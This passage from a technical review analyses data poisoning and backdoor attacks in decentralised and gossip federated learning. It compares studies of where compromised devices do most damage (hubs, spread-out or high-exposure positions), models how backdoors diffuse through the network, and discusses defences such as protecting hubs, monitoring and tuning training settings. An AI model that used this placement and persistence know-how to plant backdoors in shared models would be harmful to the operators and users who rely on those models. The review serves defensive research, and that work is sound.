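| Training | 4s, spread out | 9s, spread out | 4s, concentrated | 9s, concentrated |
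|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer to peer | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Server | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| All data in one place | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Overall accuracy fell by at most about 10 percentage points, since eight of the ten digits were hardly affected. In the spread-out case, accuracy fell more for 4s than for 9s, although no image with the label 4 had changed. The models had learned to classify many shapes that look like a 4 as 9s.

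Spreading the corrupted images across 45 devices did far more damage than concentrating them on one. But this comparison changes the number of affected devices as well as the distribution of the images. A device that has learned to label 4s as 9s doesn't become 45 times more wrong when it gets 45 times as many bad examples, and it still sends only one model. In the concentrated case, the other 49 devices were still contributing the correct distinction between the two digits. The result supports the idea that averaging dilutes bad data when few devices have it, but it doesn't show that an attacker with a fixed number of devices would do more damage by spreading the corrupted images out.

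The averaging rule used by Sabella and colleagues can give a central device disproportionate influence, although they explain the robustness by saying that averaging prevents this. The rule weights each device by its number of images, and in the concentrated case the hub has almost six times as many as any other device. A neighbour with no other links therefore gives the hub's parameters a weight of about 85 per cent. If the hub has 12 neighbours, its weight in the long-run average, calculated from powers of the mixing matrix, is about 35 per cent, compared with 11 per cent under a server that weights by the number of images.

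The hub may instead have had little effect on the scores because the corrupted updates had too little weight to change which label scored highest, as in the label-flipping experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues. Even at a weight of 35 per cent, most of the average comes from devices with correct examples.

The experiment also doesn't compare influential devices with ordinary ones, because the corrupted images were always on the most central devices. The server runs offer an indirect comparison, since no client in them is more central than another. With a server, concentrated corruption lowered the score for 4s by 3 points and the score for 9s by 5. In the peer-to-peer network, it lowered them by 6 and 9 points. The larger drops could be due to the hub's greater weight or to slower mixing.

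Distance from clean data still mattered late in training. In one simulation with 90 per cent corruption, devices linked to at least one of the five clean devices still had higher scores for 4s than the network average after 500 rounds. This is consistent with a constant learning rate, which keeps the models from becoming identical. Sabella and colleagues suggest that denser networks might be more robust because more devices would have a clean neighbour. However, they tested only very sparse networks, and extra links would also give compromised devices more neighbours.

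### A backdoor in gossip learning

In gossip learning, devices average at different times. Each device sends parameters to a neighbour from time to time, and the neighbour merges them with its own. Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues tested a backdoor in such a system in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (2024). They used an existing algorithm that can divide the parameters into several parts and send one part per message. This saves bandwidth, but a neighbour needs several messages to receive the whole model.

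The simulations used 100 or 150 devices, each with 250 MNIST images, to train a linear classifier. In the main experiments, 30 per cent of the devices were compromised. These devices added a nine-pixel trigger to 20 per cent of their images and changed those images' labels to 0, so 6 per cent of all training images had the trigger. The compromised devices otherwise followed the algorithm correctly, so the attack was data poisoning.

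The experimenters compared five kinds of network:

- one in which each device can send to 20 others
- one in which each device has 20 two-way links to random devices
- a "small-world" network, which starts as a ring with 20 links per device and then moves about half of the links at random
- one in which any two devices are linked with the same probability
- one in which a few devices have very many links and most have few (the Zipf network)

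When the compromised devices were chosen at random and messages carried only a small part of the model, clean devices in the first four networks classified 10 to 20 per cent of triggered images as 0. Pham and colleagues report that this was 10 to 20 times the rate without an attack, which implies a normal rate of about 1 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Of the four networks, the small-world network was the most resistant and the network with one-way sending was the least. The Zipf network was more vulnerable than all of them, especially when its best-connected devices were compromised.

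Devices that sent their whole model in each message were much more vulnerable to the backdoor, and they also classified ordinary images badly. The attack may not have caused this poor accuracy, however, because the experimenters compared these devices with unattacked runs that used whichever message size gave the best accuracy, not the same message size.

Pham and colleagues attribute the protection that small messages provide to dilution, because the parameters that respond to the trigger are scattered over many parts. This may be true over the 1,000 cycles they simulated, but the protection is unlikely to last. In a linear classifier, an image affects a pixel's weight only in proportion to the pixel's value. If the trigger covers pixels that are normally black, with a value of 0, clean images have no effect on those weights. The experiments also ran without the penalty that would have shrunk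 unused weights. In this case, nothing at the clean devices pulls the weights back, and small messages mainly slow their spread.

The number of compromised devices still mattered. In a Zipf network of 150 devices, five compromised ones had almost no effect on the backdoor rate. Devices also left and rejoined the network during these runs (churn), and each had a 20 per cent chance of being online in each round.

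Churn slowed learning, but in the networks with 30 per cent compromised devices, it generally had little effect on final ordinary accuracy or the final backdoor rate. However, when devices sent whole models, churn made the system less vulnerable. The similar results in the other cases are plausible because compromised devices were offline as often as clean ones, so their share of the exchanges stayed the same. An attacker could instead keep the compromised devices online all the time. In a network of 30 compromised and 70 clean devices, only 14 clean devices would then be online on average, so more than two thirds of the active devices would be compromised. Pham and colleagues left this case for later work.

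Gossip learning is hard to defend because a device receives models irregularly and from only a few others at a time. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) notes that existing defences for decentralised learning assume synchronous rounds, and calls robustness in asynchronous gossip systems an open problem.

### Accidental and deliberate corruption

Sabella and colleagues say that they aren't specifically studying attacks, and that the bad data could come from sensor noise, faulty processing or an adversary. The training rule treats these causes the same way, so relabeling 4s as 9s at one device produces identical shifts whether an attacker or a software fault does it. Their results at a strength of 0.95 are therefore reasonable evidence about simple label flipping. They may overstate the harm from ordinary accidents, because every corrupted image pushes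 the model in the same direction, whereas random errors partly cancel.

The results apply much less to an attacker who can choose what to corrupt. Every clean device in the experiment had correct 4s and 9s, which conflicted with the corrupted images. A backdoor avoids this conflict by using a trigger that clean data don't contain, so adding clean devices may delay the backdoor without removing it. An attacker can also time the corruption for the end of training. Accidental faults may be worse in one respect, since a faulty batch of sensors could affect most of a network at once, while an attacker has to gain access to each device.

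Dilution can also fail completely if the attacker doesn't follow the averaging rule. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), devices jointly adapt a language model by exchanging small sets of additional parameters. Without a defence, the attack success rate at the worst-affected clean device reached 100 per cent. The main experiment isn't pure data poisoning, because the attacker doesn't average the parameters it receives; the paper treats an attacker that does as a separate case. A device that sends its parameters but never averages gives itself a weight of 1 in the mixing matrix. Its neighbours move towards it while it stays where it is, as with the fixed parameter in the chain of three, and only training on clean data can hold them back.

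## Where in the network the compromised devices sit

Suppose nine devices form a chain and an attacker can compromise two of them. If the attacker picks devices 1 and 2, device 9 is seven edges from the nearest compromised device. If the attacker picks devices 3 and 7, no clean device is more than two edges from a compromised one. An attack that begins in step 1 therefore reaches every clean device by step 3 if it starts from devices 3 and 7, but doesn't reach device 9 until step 8 if it starts from devices 1 and 2.

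The choice also determines how much of the damage falls on clean devices. Suppose the devices train personal models with α = 1, and the attacker adds 10 to the data of both compromised devices. The final shifts of the nine devices are:

| Compromised | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8.54 | 7.08 | 2.71 | 1.03 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
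| 3 and 7 | 0.92 | 1.84 | 4.61 | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.97 | 4.61 | 1.84 | 0.92 |

The shifts add up to 20 in both cases, because the network can't change the total. When devices 1 and 2 are compromised, they increase each other's shifts and account for 15.6 of the total, which leaves 4.4 for the seven clean devices. When devices 3 and 7 are compromised, the clean devices account for 10.8, more than with any other pair in this chain. However, no single clean device then shifts by more than 1.97, whereas device 2 would shift by 4.16 if the attacker compromised devices 1 and 3. An attacker with one particular target would therefore choose different positions from one who wants to harm the whole network.

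The compromised devices' positions have a less lasting effect on a shared model. If the nine devices average with a mixing matrix whose columns add up to 1 and use a very low learning rate, every device ends up with a shift of about 2.2 whichever pair the attacker picks, so the positions matter only during training. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) point out in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* that positions don't matter at all with a central server, because a poisoned update reaches every client in one round wherever it came from.

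### Well connected or well separated

The degree of a device is its number of edges. Corruption at a device with a higher degree shifts that device less and the clean devices more. In a star of nine devices with α = 1, this time with data at the centre as well, a corruption of 10 at the centre shifts the centre by 2 and each of the other eight devices by 1, so the clean devices shift by 8 in total. The same corruption at a rim device shifts that device by 5.5 and the clean devices by 4.5 in total.

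Degree is the simplest measure of centrality, or how important a device's position in the network is. Betweenness counts how many of the shortest paths between other devices pass through a device. Eigenvector centrality gives a device a high score if its neighbours have high scores. PageRank, developed to rank web pages, is similar, but each device divides its score among its neighbours.

These measures score each device separately, and the highest-ranked devices are often close together. Suppose devices A and B share an edge and have the same four other neighbours, while device C, in another part of the network, has three neighbours of its own. A and B have the highest degrees, but if they are the compromised devices, they send parameters directly to only four clean devices. If A and C are compromised instead, they send parameters directly to eight clean devices (B, the four shared neighbours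 and C's three).

The same conflict appears in epidemics. Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks*, simulated infections on real networks, including contacts between hospital patients in Sweden. When an infection started from one person, that person's position in the dense core of the network was a better predictor of how far it spread than their number of contacts. When it started from several people at once, starting with people in the innermost core led to fewer infections than starting with the people who had the most contacts, because core members were close together and infected the same people. The largest outbreaks came from well-placed people who had no direct contact with each other.

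This result doesn't necessarily apply to federated learning, though, because averaging dilutes a shift at every device, whereas an infection copies itself in full.

### Central devices in a small-world network

In an early set of placement experiments, attacks worked better from central devices. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, trained models on handwritten digits with 60 devices, three of which (5 per cent) were compromised. Their main network was small-world, with an average of 12 links per device.

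They compared random placement with four ways of ranking devices:

- degree
- PageRank
- effective network size, which is high for devices that connect otherwise separate groups
- the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a device's neighbours that have a link between them

When the models were 90 to 93 per cent accurate on ordinary images, the backdoor was generally about twice as successful from devices with a high degree, PageRank or effective network size as from randomly chosen ones. At 97 per cent accuracy, it was highly successful from any position. Compromising central devices therefore mainly made the damage happen sooner, as one would expect with a shared model.

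An attacker who could see only a fifth of the network ended with a success rate of 98 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for one who could see all of it. Keeping the network map secret would therefore have given little protection here.

The experimenters put a trigger in half of the images at each compromised device and also multiplied that device's updates by ten. Three devices that amplify their updates this much can overwhelm their neighbours from almost anywhere in the network, which may be why their position stopped mattering. With data poisoning alone, the advantage of a central position could last longer.

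The closest test of data poisoning used 30 devices and the CIFAR-10 photographs. One device, chosen by its PageRank, had triggers in 0.5 per cent of its data and sent its updates without amplification. The backdoor succeeded in an undefended small-world network. A single well-placed device may therefore be enough, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with a less central device.

Syros and colleagues also compared three types of network and concluded that a hub-dominated one was the most vulnerable. However, that network had 576 links, compared with 360 in the small-world network and 166 in the random one. The extra links, rather than the hubs, may explain why the backdoor spread faster there.

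### Spread-out devices in networks laid out in space

In other networks, central positions were worse for the attacker than random ones. *The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2023) studies geometric networks, in which devices have random locations in a square and link to those nearby, much like wireless sensors. It compares placing the compromised devices at random, by eigenvector centrality, and far apart from each other.

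The models classified pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. With 5 of 25 devices compromised and similar data everywhere, clean devices ended with the following average accuracy:

| Placement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Central | 34.8% |
| Random | 22.3% |
| Spread out | 19.6% |

Central placement probably did badly because eigenvector centrality favours a single crowded area, which leaves devices elsewhere far from the attack. In random networks, where any two devices have the same chance of a link, the spread-out strategy lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point more than the next best strategy. The gap was equally small in geometric networks when each device had data from only three of the ten clothing classes.

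Piaseczny and colleagues also varied the size of the geometric networks from 10 to 100 devices and the compromised share from 5 to 20 per cent. They measured damage by adding up the loss of accuracy over all rounds after the attack began, so faster attacks scored higher. The spread-out strategy's largest lead over the next best was 66.5 per cent, with 5 of 100 devices compromised. With only one compromised device in a network of ten, central placement did about 20 per cent more damage than the spread-out strategy. This makes sense because the spread-out strategy picks a single device at random.

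A follow-up, *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* by Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025), added hub-dominated networks and a hybrid strategy that starts with separated devices and may swap each for a more central one nearby. In a sparse hub-dominated network with 5 of 25 devices compromised, final accuracy was 19.3 per cent with central placement, 20.4 per cent with the hybrid and 21.1 per cent with random placement. Accuracy took much longer to reach its final level with random placement.

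Central placement was no longer the most damaging strategy in larger hub-dominated networks with more compromised devices, and its effect fell sharply as the networks became denser. At medium density, random placement did more damage than every other strategy, so even choosing positions by both centrality and separation doesn't always find the most damaging ones.

The largest advantage in the follow-up was 679 per cent, for the hybrid strategy in a geometric network with 2 of 25 devices compromised. The next best strategy did only about an eighth as much damage, so the figure reflects the weakness of the alternatives as much as the strength of the hybrid.

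The follow-up also tested what happens when devices and links fail after the attacker has chosen positions. In geometric networks, the spread-out strategies remained the most damaging, but less so as failures increased. In sparse hub-dominated networks, random placement led to the lowest final accuracy unless failures were rare. Piaseczny and colleagues suggest that failures may have split these networks into separate parts. A device that was central before the failures may then reach only a small part of the remaining network.

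They also derive a lower bound on the harm and argue that choosing the devices with the highest eigenvector centrality doesn't generally maximise it. But the proof assumes that every device has the same degree. In a connected network of this kind, all devices have the same eigenvector centrality, so the theory can't explain why central devices did worse than others. The experiments are much better evidence that eigenvector centrality is not the best guide.

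### What changes if the attacker corrupts only data

In both studies by Piaseczny and colleagues, the compromised devices altered their images to increase the loss, trained on the altered images and sent the result. They also ignored everything their neighbours sent, so the attack wasn't pure data poisoning.

Suppose the attacker holds the parameters of two devices in the chain of nine at 10, whatever their neighbours send. The clean devices' shifts add up to 6.2 if those two are devices 1 and 2, and to 23.4 if they are devices 3 and 7. Separating the compromised devices therefore multiplies the damage by 3.8, compared with about 2.5 when the attacker corrupts only data. When devices 1 and 2 are both held at 10, device 1 has no effect on the clean devices, because its only neighbour, device 2, ignores it. Under data poisoning, device 2 still averages, so corruption at device 1 shifts device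 2 further and slightly increases the harm to the clean devices.

The advantage of separation should therefore carry over to data poisoning, but the experiments may overstate it. The altered images may also be unrealistic. In one test, the experimenters changed pixels by up to 1,000 units, while brightness in the original pictures only ranges from 0 to 255. A device that checked its images for plausible values would reject such changes.

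Pham and colleagues poisoned only the data in their gossip-learning experiments. They compromised 45 of 150 devices, choosing either the best-connected devices or random ones. In the small-world network, the backdoor rate differed by an average of only 1 percentage point between the two choices. In the hub-dominated Zipf network, compromising the best-connected devices raised the rate by 48 points more than compromising random ones did.

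This is strong evidence that hubs matter under data poisoning, although some of the increase may not be due to the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary images was also 38 points lower with compromised hubs, and a model that recognises digits poorly may label triggered images as 0 just because it labels many images as 0. The share of compromised devices was very high too. Most devices in a Zipf network have only one or two links, so many clean devices probably had no clean neighbour once the 45 best-connected devices were compromised.

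### Equal numbers of links, arranged differently

Gabrielli and Tolomei separated the effect of hubs from that of density by comparing six sparse networks, each with 50 devices and an average of four to five links per device. They compromised five devices in each network and trained the models on handwritten digits for 30 rounds. In one set of experiments, the compromised devices put a white square on 20 per cent of their images and changed those images' labels to 0, but trained in the same way as clean devices. They also followed the same averaging rule, except that they ignored each other's models, so the attack was close to pure data poisoning.

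The researchers also introduced a measure of exposure. For each clean device i, it adds up the fractions (Wᵗ)ᵢⱼ of a shift that arrive from every compromised device j over all rounds t, then averages these sums over the clean devices. It therefore accounts for connections, separation and the length of training. The table shows the average backdoor success rate at clean devices, in per cent, for four ways of choosing the compromised devices.

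| Network | Random | Highest degree | Spread out | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten tightly linked groups | 38.6 | 37.0 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Ten tightly linked groups with more links between them | 41.4 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Geometric | 32.3 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Hub-dominated | 19.7 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 59.5 |
| Communities with uneven degrees | 27.2 | 56.0 | 29.7 | 64.7 |
| Well-linked core, sparse periphery | 17.0 | 50.4 | 31.9 | 60.6 |

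These are averages over five runs, and some are uncertain by 10 points or more, so small differences mean little, but the main pattern is clear. Choosing devices by degree made the attack much stronger in the three networks with very uneven degrees, but not in the other three. Spreading the devices out strengthened the attack less than choosing by degree did in those three networks, and worked at least as well in the others.

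This explains much of the disagreement between the earlier studies. Piaseczny and colleagues first tested geometric and random networks, which have no large hubs, and used eigenvector centrality, which is especially likely to select devices close together. Gabrielli and Tolomei also found that eigenvector centrality was the weakest choice in the geometric network, with a success rate of 14.7 per cent. Syros and colleagues compromised only three devices in a small-world network where devices were less than two edges apart on average, so crowding mattered less. They also used other measures of centrality and looked at the early rounds, when a few extra links make the most difference.

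The table also shows that a hub-dominated network isn't always more vulnerable. When the compromised devices were placed at random, the backdoor was only about half as successful there as in the networks of tightly linked groups. The mixing matrix helps explain this, because it gives each link the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of the two devices' degrees. If a device has two links, both to hubs with 15 links, each link has a weight of 1/16, so only 12.5 per cent of a shift at this device moves on in one exchange. For a hub with 15 less-connected neighbours, the figure is 94 per cent. Most devices in a hub-dominated network have few links, so a randomly chosen one is often a poor starting point for the backdoor.

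Pham and colleagues, by contrast, found their Zipf network the most vulnerable even when the compromised devices were placed at random. They compromised 30 per cent of the devices, so hubs were much more likely to be among them. For example, in a network with five main hubs, an attacker who picks devices at random has a 58 per cent chance of missing every hub when picking 5 of 50 devices, but a 16 per cent chance when picking 45 of 150. Their devices also merged models in pairs as messages arrived, without weights that limit the influence of poorly connected devices.

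The position of the compromised devices matters less in denser networks. If five of the 25 devices in a random network are compromised and any two devices are linked with probability 0.1, a clean device has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of having no compromised neighbour. If the link probability is 0.5, that chance falls to 3 per cent, so nearly every clean device receives corrupted parameters in the first exchange, wherever the attack starts. In the follow-up by Piaseczny and colleagues, the spread-out strategy led by about 9 per cent in the sparser of these networks, while the best strategies performed almost equally well in the denser one. The pattern was less clear in geometric networks, where the spread-out strategy was well ahead at low and high densities but slightly behind random placement in between.

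### Which devices most need protection

In a network with hubs, the hubs need protection most. There are few of them, and an attacker who can't compromise them has no equally good alternative. In the hub-dominated network that Gabrielli and Tolomei tested, the attack's success rate was 59.5 per cent from the chosen positions and 19.7 per cent from random ones. Protecting the hubs would probably lower the success rate by less than this difference, because the attacker could still choose the best of the remaining devices.

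An attacker can also make up for poorly placed devices by compromising more of them. When Pham and colleagues let devices leave and rejoin a Zipf network, 40 randomly chosen compromised devices did slightly more harm than the 20 best-connected ones. Protecting hubs therefore doesn't remove the need to keep the total number of compromised devices low.

Protecting a few devices is much less useful in a network of tightly linked groups, because an attacker who can't compromise one device can compromise another in the same group to nearly the same effect. Random placement was nearly as harmful there as the attacker's best placement. An operator would gain more by checking data on all devices or by limiting what each device accepts from its neighbours. In a geometric network, compromised devices do much more harm in some positions than in others. The exposure measure is a better guide to these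 positions than a list of the best-connected devices, which won't identify them. An operator who knows the mixing matrix can calculate the exposure measure without training any models.

The operator can also reduce hubs' influence by changing the weights. Under plain averaging, a device's long-run influence is proportional to its degree plus one, so a hub with 20 links has seven times as much influence as a device with two. A mixing matrix whose rows and columns both add up to 1 makes long-run influence equal, but hubs keep their early advantage. Gabrielli and Tolomei used such a matrix, and hubs still did much more harm within 30 rounds.

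Influential positions are also sensible places to monitor. Piaseczny and colleagues suggest concentrating monitoring where compromised devices could do the most damage. Pan and Tang consider the network's shape when placing devices that audit their neighbours.

Anyone testing a defence should try several placements of the compromised devices, including the most harmful ones they can find. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested a defence called BALANCE, in which devices reject models that differ too much from their own, in a ring of 20 devices with four compromised. The backdoor success rate was 16.0 per cent with the positions used in the original tests of BALANCE. It rose to 82.4 per cent when the same attack used four other devices.

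## A diffusion model of backdoors and its test on twenty devices

The exposure measure of Gabrielli and Tolomei adds up everything that reaches a clean device from the compromised ones and assumes none of it fades. In March 2026, Pan and Tang published a model that includes fading. It uses one number per device and one equation per round to describe a backdoor in a peer-to-peer network, so an operator who knows the mixing matrix can calculate which clean devices a backdoor would affect most. They compared its predictions with training runs on 20 devices.

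### Mixing, fading and injection

Let sᵢ(t) be the strength of the backdoor in device i's parameters after round t, and let s(t) list the strengths of all devices. The model is

s(t+1) = (I − Λ) W s(t) + u

The product W s(t) gives each device the weighted average of its own backdoor strength and its neighbours'. Λ is a diagonal matrix of fading rates. At a clean device, training on clean data removes a fraction λ of that average and leaves 1 − λ. A compromised device has a fading rate of 0 because its own data maintain the backdoor. The vector u holds the amount each compromised device adds in every round, with 0 for clean devices.

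Suppose one compromised and one clean device average with weights of 0.5, λ is 0.3, and the compromised device adds 1 per round. After round 1, the strengths are 1 for the compromised device and 0 for the clean one. Their average is 0.5, so after round 2 the compromised device has 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the clean device has 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. After round 3, the strengths are 1.93 and 0.65.

The model resembles an epidemic, with W as the contacts, λ as the recovery rate and u as a steady supply of new cases from outside. But people stay infected after infecting others, so a single case can start an outbreak, whereas averaging only redistributes the existing backdoor strength. However well connected the network is, its highest strength can't rise unless the attacker adds more. The strengths also have no upper limit, while the number of infections in an epidemic can't exceed the population.

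### Where the strengths settle

Write A for (I − Λ)W. Starting from zero, the strengths after t rounds are

s(t) = u + Au + A²u + … + Aᵗ⁻¹u

Each term is what remains of the injection from one particular round. If the sum converges, its limit s* no longer changes from round to round, so s* = As* + u and therefore

s* = (I − A)⁻¹ u

Pan and Tang prove that the sum converges if every device can reach every other along the links and at least one clean device has a fading rate above zero. Everything in a connected network eventually passes through that device, which removes part of it.

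In the two-device example, the settled strengths satisfy s₁ = 0.5s₁ + 0.5s₂ + 1 and s₂ = 0.7(0.5s₁ + 0.5s₂), which gives s₁ = 4.33 for the compromised device and s₂ = 2.33 for the clean one.

If the columns of W add up to 1, the strengths of all clean devices together settle at (1 − λ)/λ times the injection, whatever the network looks like. With λ = 0.3, this factor is 2.33, as in the example. Averaging leaves the total unchanged, so once the strengths have settled, clean training must remove as much in each round as the attacker adds. Ten clean devices would therefore share the same total that the single clean device has in the example.

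### A bound based on distance

For a single compromised device that adds u per round, Pan and Tang give an upper bound on the strength at a clean device d edges away. It is zero up to and including round d, which is the one-edge-per-step rule again. After that it is

sᵢ(t) ≤ u (1 − λ)ᵈ [1 + (1 − λ) + (1 − λ)² + … + (1 − λ)ᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵈ]

The factor (1 − λ)ᵈ appears because the backdoor goes through clean training at least d times on the way. The sum in brackets grows as later injections arrive and approaches 1/λ. With λ = 0.3, the bound approaches 2.33u at distance 1, 1.63u at distance 2 and 0.56u at distance 5. The clean device in the example settles exactly at its bound.

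The bound fails if the compromised device gives its own parameters more weight. Suppose it gives itself a weight of 0.9 and the clean device 0.1, while the clean device still averages evenly. The first equation becomes s₁ = 0.9s₁ + 0.1s₂ + u, and the second is unchanged. The backdoor's strength settles at 21.67u on the compromised device and 11.67u on the clean device, and the clean device's value is five times the bound. The clean device exceeds the bound from round 6 on. After 15 rounds, the length of Pan and Tang's experiments, its backdoor strength is 5.2u and the bound is 2.3u.

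The mistake is in the step of the proof that replaces A with (1 − λ)W for every device. This is correct for clean devices, but by the model's definition the backdoor doesn't fade at a compromised one. The proof therefore discounts the backdoor for every round it spends at its source. If the backdoor faded at the compromised device at the same rate as at the others, the bound would be right, and the clean device in the second example would settle at 1.62u.

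The two examples differ in their mixing matrices. The rows of W add up to 1 in both, which is all the proof requires. In the first example, the columns also add up to 1, which is enough to keep the settled strengths within the bound in any network with one compromised device. In Pan and Tang's description of the attacker, however, compromised devices keep a weight of 1 − ε for themselves, with ε as small as the attacker likes, so the columns no longer add up to 1. In the two-device network, the clean device then settles at 1.17u/ε, which can be arbitrarily large.

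The bound's decay with distance still holds, and only its assumption about how strong a compromised device can become is wrong. A clean device's strength is at most 1 − λ times the highest strength that went into its average. A device d edges from the nearest compromised one therefore has at most (1 − λ)ᵈ times the strength of the strongest compromised device. In the second example, this limit is 0.7 × 21.67u, or 15.2u. In real training, a compromised device's strength is unlikely to grow without limit either, because a model that has already learned the trigger gains little from further training on it.

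### How fast clean training removes a backdoor

The model's predictions depend heavily on λ, the rate at which a backdoor fades during clean training. At λ = 0.3, a backdoor loses half its strength in two rounds, but measurements on server-based systems suggest that fading can be far slower.

Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, measured how long four backdoor attacks lasted after the attacker had left. They used the 50%-lifespan, which is the number of rounds from the end of the attack to the last round in which the backdoor works on more than half of the triggered inputs. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10 of them compromised, and drew 10 clients per round. The attack lasted 200 rounds, and training continued for another 4,000.

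A regression over all the tested settings gives a lifespan of about 159 rounds for average settings. If the backdoor's strength halved in that time, λ would be about 0.004 instead of 0.3, and the factor (1 − λ)/λ would be about 230 instead of 2.33. The conversion is rough, because the success rate isn't proportional to the strength and these attackers controlled the training process as well as the data. But it shows how much the predicted damage depends on λ, which differs greatly between systems.

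The clean devices' training settings greatly affect the lifespan. The table gives the smallest and largest reductions, across the four attacks, in the longest lifespan the attacker could achieve.

| Change at the clean devices | Reduction in longest lifespan |
|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 87 to 100% |
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 | 62 to 100% |
| Passes through the data per round from 2 to 20 | over 91% |
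| Images per training step from 128 to 32 | over 70% |

Three of these changes increase the size or number of clean training steps in each round. Weight decay instead shrinks every parameter a little in each step, including those that respond only to the trigger.

Good settings need not reduce accuracy much. For the attack A3FL, which adapts its trigger during training, Lachnit and Karame shortened the backdoor's lifespan by up to 98.6 per cent, while ordinary accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. They also found that in the original tests of A3FL, the clean devices' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. With a constant rate of 0.02, the lifespan fell by up to 79 per cent, though ordinary accuracy fell by up to 9.7 per cent. A3FL's reputation for lasting therefore came partly from tests in which the clean devices were hardly learning.

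*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for backdoors in server-based systems, gives further reasons for caution about published results. The official code for A3FL allowed triggered images to have impossible pixel values, and the attack became much weaker when Dao and colleagues corrected this. Neurotoxin, the attack designed to avoid parameters that clean devices update, used the same data for poisoned training and testing.

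Pan and Tang's model lets each device have its own λ, which can account for different training settings. But it has only one strength per device, so it can't represent a backdoor that partly fades within a few rounds and partly stays in parameters that clean training never changes.

### An earlier test on a line of ten

The idea that averaging spreads an attack while local training pushes it back is older than this model. In *Resilience of Wireless Ad Hoc Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks*, Tezuka, Ochiai and colleagues (2022) wrote the averaging step as a diffusion equation for devices in a line. If an attacker keeps sending the same fixed model into one end and no device trains locally, every device ends up with the attacker's model. With local training, each device's model settles where the pull from its neighbours balances the pull from its own data.

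The test used ten devices that classified handwritten digits, each holding mostly images of a single digit. From epoch 500 to epoch 2,000, an attacker at one end sent a fixed model every epoch. Accuracy fell only at the nearest one to three devices, while the others mostly stayed above 90 per cent. After the attacker left, all devices reached between 91 and 95 per cent, higher than before the attack and in most cases higher than in runs without an attack.

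Three of the four models the attacker sent may have caused this improvement. They were trained on the full digit collection with the labels of one or two digits changed, so they probably gave the devices useful information about the other digits, which most devices rarely saw.

The change in parameters spread much farther along the line than the damage did. When the attacker swapped the labels of two digits, all ten devices moved to roughly half their original distance from the attacker's model, yet most classified as well as before. A strength calculated from the network therefore does not predict errors. The attack was also easier to resist than a backdoor, because the devices had correctly labelled digits that contradicted it. Tezuka and colleagues left backdoors for later work and suggested that backdoors might break up as they spread.

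### Twenty devices and two tasks

Pan and Tang tested their diffusion model on backdoors, using networks of 20 devices that trained for 15 rounds. In the first task, a language model with 67 million parameters sorted sentences from medical abstracts into five types, such as methods and results. Pan and Tang limited the training data to 1,000 sentences, or 50 per device if shared equally. In the second task, a much smaller neural network with 0.27 million parameters recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

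The compromised devices trained on examples with a trigger and a false label, then altered the resulting parameters before sending them. The results therefore don't apply directly to an attacker who can only corrupt data. In the text task, the trigger was a pattern added to the numbers that represent a word inside the model, and no change to the text would produce it exactly.

To test the model, Pan and Tang ranked the devices by predicted strength and by measured attack success rate, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of device pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.49 for text and 0.68 for traffic signs. If there were no ties, the model ordered about 75 per cent of pairs correctly for text and 84 per cent for traffic signs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

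The model therefore helps identify the worst-affected devices, but ranking them is an easy test. If every prediction were ten times too high, tau would be the same, so the test can't detect an error like the one in the bound. It is also a weak check on the value of λ, which was 0.3 in both tasks. For example, in a chain with one compromised device at the end, the model predicts that the strength falls with distance for every λ above zero. Comparing the model's ranking with one based on distance alone, or on the number of compromised neighbours, would show how much the full model adds.

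Pan and Tang also varied how strongly the compromised devices pushed their changes. As the push grew stronger, the success rate rose smoothly in the text task, but for traffic signs it rose steeply after a small increase. They describe this steep rise as a phase transition. The diffusion model can't explain it because the model is linear, so doubling the injection doubles every strength. The jump more likely comes from the classifier switching from one label to another, as in the label-flipping experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed stable throughout.

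### Two kinds of network

The experiments compared a hub-dominated network with a random-regular one, in which the links are random but every device has the same number of them. The table gives the average percentage attack success rate over three runs under plain averaging, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Task | Compromised devices | Hub-dominated | Random-regular |
|---|---|---|---|
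| Text | 10% | 39.3 (13.9) | 61.0 (6.6) |
| Text | 20% | 54.2 (2.6) | 71.8 (2.7) |
| Text | 30% | 59.4 (14.7) | 75.4 (1.8) |
| Traffic signs | 10% | 23.8 (13.4) | 47.7 (4.2) |
| Traffic signs | 20% | 49.1 (20.5) | 72.7 (18.3) |
| Traffic signs | 30% | 59.9 (6.2) | 72.6 (21.9) |

The backdoor did better in the random-regular network in all six comparisons. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but a consistent pattern across two tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

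Pan and Tang suggest that backdoors spread faster in random-regular networks because these have higher connectivity and a smaller diameter. They don't report the diameters or numbers of links of their networks, so their results don't support this explanation, and regular networks don't generally have smaller diameters. In a network of 20 devices with four links each, a device can reach at most 16 others within two links. At least three devices are farther away, so the diameter is at least 3. A star of 20 devices has a diameter of 2 with fewer than half as many links.

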